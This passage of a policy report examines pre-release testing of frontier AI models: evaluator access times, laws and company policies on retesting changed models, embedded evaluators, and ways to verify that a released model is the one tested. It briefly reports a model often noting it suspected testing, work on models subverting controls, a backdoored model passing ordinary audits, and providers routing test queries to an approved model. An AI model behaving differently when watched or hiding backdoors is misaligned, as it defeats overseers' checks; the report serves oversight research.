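But every repair makes the model less like the version the evaluators tested, as happened when Anthropic retrained Claude Opus 4 after Apollo's warning. An early test that leads to a big repair was useful, but the repair also makes its results out of date.

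Safeguards and tools are better tested late, because they often reach their final form only in the last days before release. Tests of the model's underlying ability take the longest and are better done early, with refusals switched off. Late training can still raise ability, so someone has to repeat at least a few of these ability tests before release.

Charnock and colleagues write that longer access takes up the developer's staff time, increases the risk of leaks and can interfere with release schedules. They think companies can control leaks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. The schedule is probably the harder problem, because a rival may release first if the company waits.

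### How much time have evaluators had?

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects published access times, mostly from system cards and evaluators' reports. Its author, miclchen, compiled them with the help of an AI model and did some spot checks. Several entries concern METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Time for testing | Timing before release |
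|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.5** (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint, date not given |
| **o3** (April 2025) | METR | 15 days in the system card, "three weeks" in METR's report | Not given |
| **GPT-5** (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | First checkpoint 28 days before |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** (September 2025) | AISI | Less than a week | Snapshot 7 days before |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days | Began 11 days before |
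| **Claude Opus 4.6** (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | Not given |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Apollo Research | Not given | Checkpoints 12 and 10 days before |
| **GPT-5.5** (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Finished 14 days before |

The two figures for o3 agree if the system card counted working days.

Outside testers seem to have had longer documented access to GPT-5 than to any other recent model. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, after 17 working days. OpenAI released the model six days later, which left enough time to postpone the launch or tighten a filter, but hardly enough to retrain the model and test it again.

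Apollo had much less time to test Claude Opus 4.6. It received checkpoints on a Saturday and the following Monday, and Anthropic released the model on the Thursday of the next week. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested. Apollo would have needed new experiments to learn much about such a model. It expected these to take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. This was better than publishing an all-clear based on weak evidence, but it left the public without Apollo's judgement on a model that millions of people could use.

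These entries may not be typical, since many developers have never published how long outsiders had to test their models. A long testing period can also cover several versions of a model. Outside testers of GPT-4o worked on successive snapshots from early March to late June 2024, and the model was released midway through that period. OpenAI also reported in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

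### What the law requires when a model changes

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. Developers can comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Those that haven't signed must show that they comply in some other way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

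Developers that sign the Code of Practice must send regulators a report on a model's risks before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must update the report when they have reason to believe that their justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The code's examples of changes that could undermine it include further training, extra tools and more computing power for each answer. If a developer makes such a change on purpose, it must finish a new risk assessment before users get the changed model.

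Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless they cannot find a suitable evaluator or the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The safety comparison depends partly on benchmark scores, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Benchmarks are an unreliable basis for the second exemption, because two checkpoints can match on one test and differ widely on another.

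Under the code, at least 20 business days of outside testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. Even METR's 17 days on GPT-5 fell short. The code sets no separate period for retesting a changed model. It also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define that in practical terms, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels. At the lowest, which they think might suit a minor update, evaluators can query the model but get minimal information about it. But evaluators with so little information can't tell whether the update was minor.

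California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. In that report, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The law requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has been "substantially modified" and so needs a new report. It does not define the term itself. Developers don't have to commission an outside test, but they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company would therefore be taking a legal risk if it announced that outsiders had cleared the released model when they had tested only an earlier checkpoint.

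New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, including the duty to report on substantially modified models. The federal bill that would give the National Security Agency access to such models has not become law.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models under voluntary agreements. They can ask to see a changed model but have no power to delay its release. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

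### What the companies' own policies require

The leading developers' safety frameworks once gave numerical triggers for a new evaluation. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that combines training computation with better methods), or after six months of accumulated further training and similar improvements. Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate again after a sixfold increase, or after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Two weeks of late training would have been too short to reach either time threshold.

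Later versions rely more on judgement:

- **Anthropic** (February 2026) publishes reports on the risks of its models every few months. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must explain how that model changes the analysis.
- **OpenAI** (April 2025) evaluates every frontier model it plans to release. It also evaluates an existing model again after an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or after a significant change in deployment that makes its earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable.
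- **Google DeepMind** (September 2025) assesses the first release of a new frontier model, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

OpenAI's wording covers tools most clearly, because it treats significant new features as a possible change in deployment. Google DeepMind's wording could cover a tool that gives the model a new ability. Anthropic's wording compares the new model with the models in the company's last report, so a late change that brings the new model up to their level, but not well past it, might not count.

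All three triggers are circular. They call for testing when a company finds that a model has become materially more capable, but the company often has to test the model to find that out. Lightweight automated tests at fixed intervals would avoid this problem, and the EU code calls for something similar during development. None of the three triggers requires the company to bring back the outside evaluators.

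### Have developers kept their promise to embed evaluators?

An external evaluator working inside the company could follow a model through training instead of waiting for a checkpoint. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outsiders this access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. By early December, Anthropic had carried out its commitment with one evaluator, and OpenAI had begun pilots that fell short of its pledge.

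Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team's six members have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

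Anthropic's other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reported that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

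METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence redaction can keep from readers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, and said that publishing the details could help others speed up their AI R&D too. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also described the project as separate from the embedding commitment.

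OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research** is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists training, evaluations and internal use among the things it will study.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to checkpoints from that run.
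- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to that. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for further access, though Transluce may publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who are not on an approved list, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).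 OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers called the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi agreed with them but still welcomed the pilots, and noted that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in ways that might prevent a firm conclusion.

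With access to checkpoints, METR could learn a good deal about how a model changes during training. But neither company has announced that an embedded evaluator will compare the last version outsiders tested with the released version. Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about internal-only models, so if OpenAI tested one checkpoint internally and released another, Transluce might be unable to publish a comparison of the two.

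OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but the model may change again before the report comes out. The report therefore needs to identify the version tested.

### One model, two more weeks and a new tool

Suppose a developer called Larkspur has $2 billion in annual revenue, has signed the EU code and sells its models in Europe and the United States. Outside evaluators spend four weeks in October 2026 testing a checkpoint. The checkpoint scores 35% on a hacking test, below the 60% that Larkspur has set as the danger level. Larkspur then trains the model for two more weeks, mostly on programming, and connects a tool that lets the model run commands on a rented server. Larkspur plans to release the model on 14 December.

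| | What Larkspur must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| **EU code** | Assess the model it will release and report to regulators first | How far the October results still apply, and whether outsiders should repeat any tests |
| **California** | Publish a transparency report by release day | How to describe the changes, provided it does not mislead |
| **New York** | No transparency report yet, because the law starts in January | Whether to follow the new rules early |
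| **AISI and CAISI** | Only what it has agreed with them | Whether to offer the new version |
| **October evaluators** | Only what their contract requires | Whether to tell them and invite them back |

The evaluators are best placed to judge whether their results still hold, but none of the rules in the table requires Larkspur to tell them about the changes.

If Larkspur had made the same two changes after releasing the model, the test under the EU code would be whether they materially undermined Larkspur's case for accepting the risks. California would require a new report only if the model counted as "substantially modified" under Larkspur's own published criteria. Larkspur could argue in good faith that two weeks of training was routine and that the tool was a product feature.

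Testing would show what that argument leaves out. Say the extra training raises the hacking score by 3 points and the tool raises it by 14, while the test's own error is 8 points:

35 (October score) + 3 (training) + 14 (tool) + 8 (test error) = 60 (danger level)

The total would be 46 with the training alone and 57 with the tool alone. If separate teams approve the training and the tool, each can correctly find that its own change leaves the model below the danger level, even though the model with both changes reaches it.

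Larkspur should therefore rerun the hacking test with both changes in place. It should also attack the safeguards again, since the server gives an attacker a new place to hide instructions for the model. Neither change is meant to improve the model at biology, so a small sample of the biology test is probably enough if the October score was well below the danger level.

### Would two rounds of testing work?

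In a two-stage scheme, evaluators get a checkpoint about seven weeks before release and spend four of those weeks on deep tests. The developer makes repairs and finishes the product. About a week before release, it freezes a candidate and gives the evaluators a list of everything that has changed. They spend three to five working days on a review of changes, in which they:

- run the same automated tests on the old checkpoint and the new candidate, with the same tools and budgets
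- test any new tool or setting
- try to break the final safeguards
- publish which versions they tested and what they could not check.

Parts of this already happen, since some outside evaluators of o3 and GPT-5.5 had both early and late checkpoints. The scheme would make the second round of testing routine and reserve time for it in the schedule.

A review of three to five days could still be useful because it would mostly repeat tests that had already worked on the earlier checkpoint. Apollo, by contrast, would have had to develop new experiments for Claude Opus 4.6 in that time. The short review would be good at detecting a higher hacking score, but it would probably miss a kind of misbehaviour nobody had looked for. If the candidate identifies many more tests as tests than the earlier version did, the evaluators should ask for more time.

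A review that follows the developer's list of changes can miss a change that is left off the list or looks harmless on it, a weakness that mattered a great deal with MCAS. Evaluators should run a fixed set of broad tests whatever the list contains. These tests wouldn't catch everything, but they would make the review less dependent on the developer's opinion of its own work.

Developers could fairly object that a freeze delays safety fixes. Someone may find a jailbreak two days before launch, and the company shouldn't leave it open until the evaluators return. A sensible rule would let the developer tighten a filter at once and have outsiders check it within, say, a week, because a tighter filter can be set up wrongly. More training or a new tool should still restart the short review.

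A shortage of evaluators may limit testing more than a shortage of time. METR and Apollo already test models for several developers, and Apollo is now committing six people to OpenAI for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that when METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The investigators acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Two full rounds for every minor update would overwhelm the available evaluators, so new models and large jumps in capability should get the deep round, and the updates in between should get the short one.

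The hardest objection to answer is that the second round may not affect the launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards, and this broke no rule. A developer could reduce this problem by announcing before the short review which results would lead it to postpone the launch. Larkspur, for example, could commit to waiting if the hacking score plus the test error reached 60%. It could still launch after such a result, but people would know it had broken its commitment.

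## How could an outsider check that the released model is the one that was tested?

An outsider could compare cryptographic hashes of the tested and released models, have secure hardware sign a statement of what it is running, or compare the two models' answers statistically. Researchers and smaller companies have built working examples of all three methods. But no frontier laboratory or government institute appears to have publicly used any of them to show that a released model is the one that was tested, so evaluators still rely mostly on the developer's word.

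A model's name doesn't show whether the model has changed since it was tested. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that it had become too agreeable and reversed the update within four days, all under the same name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, use this example to argue that a safety finding is of little use if nobody can later work out which system it described. They also studied system_fingerprint, a code that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers to identify the configuration that produced them. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, they found that none of the names reliably led to one configuration, even those of dated versions. A customer can't tell whether a new code reflects a change to the model or only to the server software.

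Repeating the safety tests wouldn't confirm the model's identity either. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that red-teaming a model cannot verify that it is the expected checkpoint.

### Hashing the files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash, that is often 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit changes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An evaluator who records the hash of the tested weights can therefore check a later file against it without keeping a copy of the weights.

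Hashing the weights alone would miss changes to the rest of the released system, so the developer also needs to hash a list of the instructions, safeguards, tools and settings. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical developer that trained its model for two more weeks and added a tool, brings its evaluators back for a short review. They finish on 11 December, and Larkspur releases the model on 14 December. These are the first four characters of each hash:

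| | Reviewed on 11 December | Live on 14 December |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| **Standing instructions** | 04ab | 04ab |
| **Hacking filter** | e93d | 51f0 |
| **Tools** | b2c8 | b2c8 |
| **Settings** | 6a77 | 6a77 |

Suppose an engineer edits the filter that blocks hacking requests after evaluators have tested it. The edit might correct a spelling mistake in a comment, or raise the score at which the filter blocks a request from 0.5 to 0.9. Either edit would completely change the file's hash, so the evaluators would have to see the new file or retest the filter to learn whether the change matters.

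A developer can publish a hash of its weights and still keep them secret, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. Short files are easier to expose. If Larkspur's standing instructions are only a few lines long, a rival could guess the wording, hash each guess and look for a match. The standard solution is a commitment, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines as a code computed from the file together with a random number. The code reveals nothing about the file, but the developer cannot later pass off a different file as the original.

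The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, would apply commitments much more widely. Its paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists rules that governments might agree on, including one that would require commitments to every checkpoint, and to the software around the model, to be filed with at least one independent body. An evaluator could then show which checkpoint it had tested even if the developer later disputed it.

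Larkspur could hash one set of files and serve another, so someone still has to confirm that the hashed files are the ones used to answer users' requests.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program inside a secure enclave, an encrypted area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip can also sign a statement of what it loaded there, using a secret key that nobody can extract. Anyone with the chipmaker's public key can check the signature.

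Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to link a test result to the model that users reach:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too big for the enclave, the developer compresses it inside one. The enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
2. **Testing.** The developer loads the encrypted model, and the evaluator loads the encrypted test. Neither can see the other's files. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test, which goes into a public log.
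3. **Use.** When the developer later loads a model to serve users, the enclave checks its hash against the log and refuses to run a different one. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the test result.

Keeping the test secret from the developer is a real advantage, since a developer that knew the questions could train the model on them.

The preparation step gives weaker assurance. It lets a developer test the compressed model, release the full one, and prove that the compressed model was made from the full one. This doesn't prove that the two behave the same, because compression can change what a model does. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), although other differences in the setup may explain part of the gap.

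Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at 4 bits per weight. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. At their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor, and they expected a version on GPUs with enclave support to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. In June 2025 they reported that such GPUs could not yet work together on one model, which would have ruled out the largest models.

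Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to open models running in enclaves, describes a system for much larger files. Attestation normally covers what a computer loads as it starts, but the computer loads the weights later. Tinfoil therefore includes their expected hash in the startup configuration, along with software that checks every 4-kilobyte block of the weights as the computer reads it. If a block doesn't match, the computer can't load it. Android phones have used the same checking software since 2013 to detect tampering.

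Tinfoil packaged and hashed Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model, in under 14 minutes. The checks made loading about 80% slower, but the model then ran at full speed. These results are the vendor's own, though it has published the code. Tinfoil says the method also works for private weights, because users can check that the hash stays the same without seeing the weights.

The signed statement covers only what the developer puts inside the enclave. If Larkspur runs its hacking filter on a separate server, it could switch the filter off without invalidating any signature. Users also have to trust the chipmaker, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves.

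As a purely mathematical alternative, the developer can prove, without revealing the model, that a committed model produced a given answer. Such proofs have been far too slow for large models. In one 2022 experiment, a proof took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image model.

### Comparing the answers

An outsider without access to the files can still compare the answers the two versions give to a set of prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a standard two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt in the set, both versions have the same probability of giving any particular answer. The test measures how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if that were true.

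Suppose evaluators ask the tested version ten times to name a colour, and it answers "blue" seven times and "red" three times. They ask the released version the same question, and it answers "blue" three times and "red" seven times.

The evaluators then count matching pairs. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and within each version 24 of them match, or 53.3%. Between the versions there are 100 pairs, of which 42 match. The test statistic adds the two rates within the versions and subtracts twice the rate between them:

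0.533 + 0.533 − 2 × 0.42 ≈ 0.23

If the versions were the same, answers from different versions would match about as often as answers from the same version, and the statistic would be close to zero. To find out whether 0.23 is surprisingly high, the evaluators pool all 20 answers, repeatedly split them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculate the statistic each time. About 18% of these splits give a statistic at least as high (p ≈ 0.18), so chance is a reasonable explanation.

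If the evaluators collect 40 answers from each version and get the same proportions, 28 to 12 and 12 to 28, the statistic is about 0.30. Only about 0.07% of shuffles produce a statistic at least that large. The difference between the versions is about the same as before, but the larger sample makes chance an unlikely explanation. A large enough sample could also reveal a difference too small to matter, so the evaluators need to look at the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

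Gao and colleagues compared longer answers by counting how often two of them had the same token in the same position. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, their test detected a typical compressed or watermarked model about 77% of the time. It also usually detected further training, even after just 42 steps. When they trained one model on computer code, the change was detectable in how it continued Wikipedia articles.

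In summer 2024, they ran the test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per check. At 11 of them, the answers differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as if the company had substituted another model altogether. The test couldn't show why, and an undisclosed change need not be dishonest. One company, Together.ai, passed every test even though it had disclosed that it used compression, so a pass doesn't prove that the weights are identical. (Liang co-founded Together.ai, but did this work at Stanford and did not share the results with it before publication.)

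Outsiders could make that comparison because Meta had published the weights. For a closed model, the evaluators would have to save answers from the checkpoint they tested, using the same instructions and settings as the released system. The comparison would be more useful after the short review than after the October tests. Larkspur's two weeks of further training would almost certainly make the answers differ, but the evaluators already knew about that. They need to know whether anything changed after 11 December.

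#### Later tests and ways to evade them

More recent tests can detect smaller changes, usually because the developer gives more help. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the first token of its answer, which some services provide. It could detect a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Across hundreds of live services, it found dozens of unexplained changes.

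*DiFR* (2025) requires a trusted reference copy of the model and the random seed, the number that determines the service's random choices. A checker with both can work out almost exactly what output the service should have produced. The method detected almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, when a model had been compressed to 4 bits. A developer that keeps its model private would have to let someone it trusts hold or run the reference copy.

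Researchers have also used output tests to check whether a service has substituted an entirely different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three "shadow" services, which claim to provide well-known models through unofficial channels. At one of them, the answers supposedly from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from those of the official models on mathematics and science tests.

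A dishonest provider can try to recognise test questions and send only those to the approved model, or mix answers from two models. The rank-based test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) is meant to be harder to fool. In experiments on GPT-2, an old and very small model, *Trust from afar* found that detecting a modification depended more on the choice of questions than on the kind of modification. A model with a hidden backdoor passed every ordinary set of questions, but one query of the right kind exposed it.

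*IMMACULATE* (2026) combines output checks with a commitment to the model, which the provider publishes. With each answer, the provider also returns a commitment to the model's internal scores for possible next tokens. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, gets an answer, then reveals its identity and demands proof that the committed model produced that answer. The provider can't switch models for the test because it learns of the test only after answering.

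### When the weights match but the rest differs

Even if the weights match, the developer may have loosened a filter or added a tool, and either change could make the released system more dangerous than the one the evaluators tested.

Even when the weights are the same, output settings can differ between testing and release. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability evaluations of GPT-5 at a higher verbosity than customers could select, and warned that verbosity can affect scores. The tests may therefore have slightly overstated what customers could get from the same weights, which is safer than understating it.

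Comparing outputs can detect some of these changes, because it tests whatever system users reach. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists new standing instructions among the changes that such tests have to deal with. But a test that asks the model to continue a Wikipedia article won't detect a filter that acts only on hacking requests. To check that filter, evaluators would have to include hacking requests in their prompts, which a provider could recognise more easily.

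Developers also serve different configurations to different people at the same time, for example when they try out an update on a few customers or follow a country's rules. The developer would therefore need to publish a separate list of hashes for each configuration, and the evaluator would have to say which configurations its findings apply to.

### Written assurances and inspection

METR's work on GPT-5 shows what a developer's written assurances can add. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits the answers with increasing its confidence that its results weren't misleading. According to the system card from OpenAI, the company told METR that:

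- it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's core results
- it knew of no internal tools or techniques that would drastically improve performance.

Outsiders can't easily discover any of this by testing, and a hash wouldn't reveal it. But none of the published examples is an assurance that OpenAI would release the same weights METR had tested. The checklist may have included one, but METR left its exact wording out of the public report, as METR staff member Lucas Sato explained in an online comment.

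METR also left a safety margin for later changes, judging that its conclusions would probably still hold after an improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

In its report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and assumed they were true. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received what it called the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, and updated answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Receiving the final checkpoint is an improvement on receiving an early one, but METR gave readers no way to confirm that users got the same version.

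An auditor with access to the company could check that the released model is the one that was tested, much as regulators inspect finished aircraft and nuclear plants. The auditor would choose some of the servers at random, watch an engineer hash the files on them, and compare the hashes with the evaluator's record. The auditor would also read the log of changes to instructions, filters and tools since the tests. METR's embedded team at Anthropic cannot see the model's architecture, but it would not need to for this check. The auditor would still rely on the company's own software and see the servers only on the day of the visit. Attestation would help with these limitations.

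### Does anyone do this at release?

Ristea and Mavroudis call OpenAI's system_fingerprint the most detailed identifier a provider now offers, but they found it inadequate. System cards identify checkpoints less precisely. OpenAI's GPT-5 card labels the two versions that SecureBio tested "July 13" and "July 26", and outsiders can't use a date to verify a model file.

Outsiders also have trouble checking AI developers' claims about things other than model identity. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 developers and judged that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with the claims.

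Developers' legitimate interest in keeping their weights and filters secret doesn't explain the absence of hashes. Larkspur could give its evaluators a cryptographic commitment to each part of the system on 11 December and publish the same commitments in its system card. This would take minutes of computing and reveal almost nothing, though keeping the commitments up to date would show how often Larkspur changed each part. Without an inspection or attestation, the public would still have to trust Larkspur to serve those files. But if investigators examined the servers after a dispute or an accident, they could establish whether the evaluators had tested what was running there.
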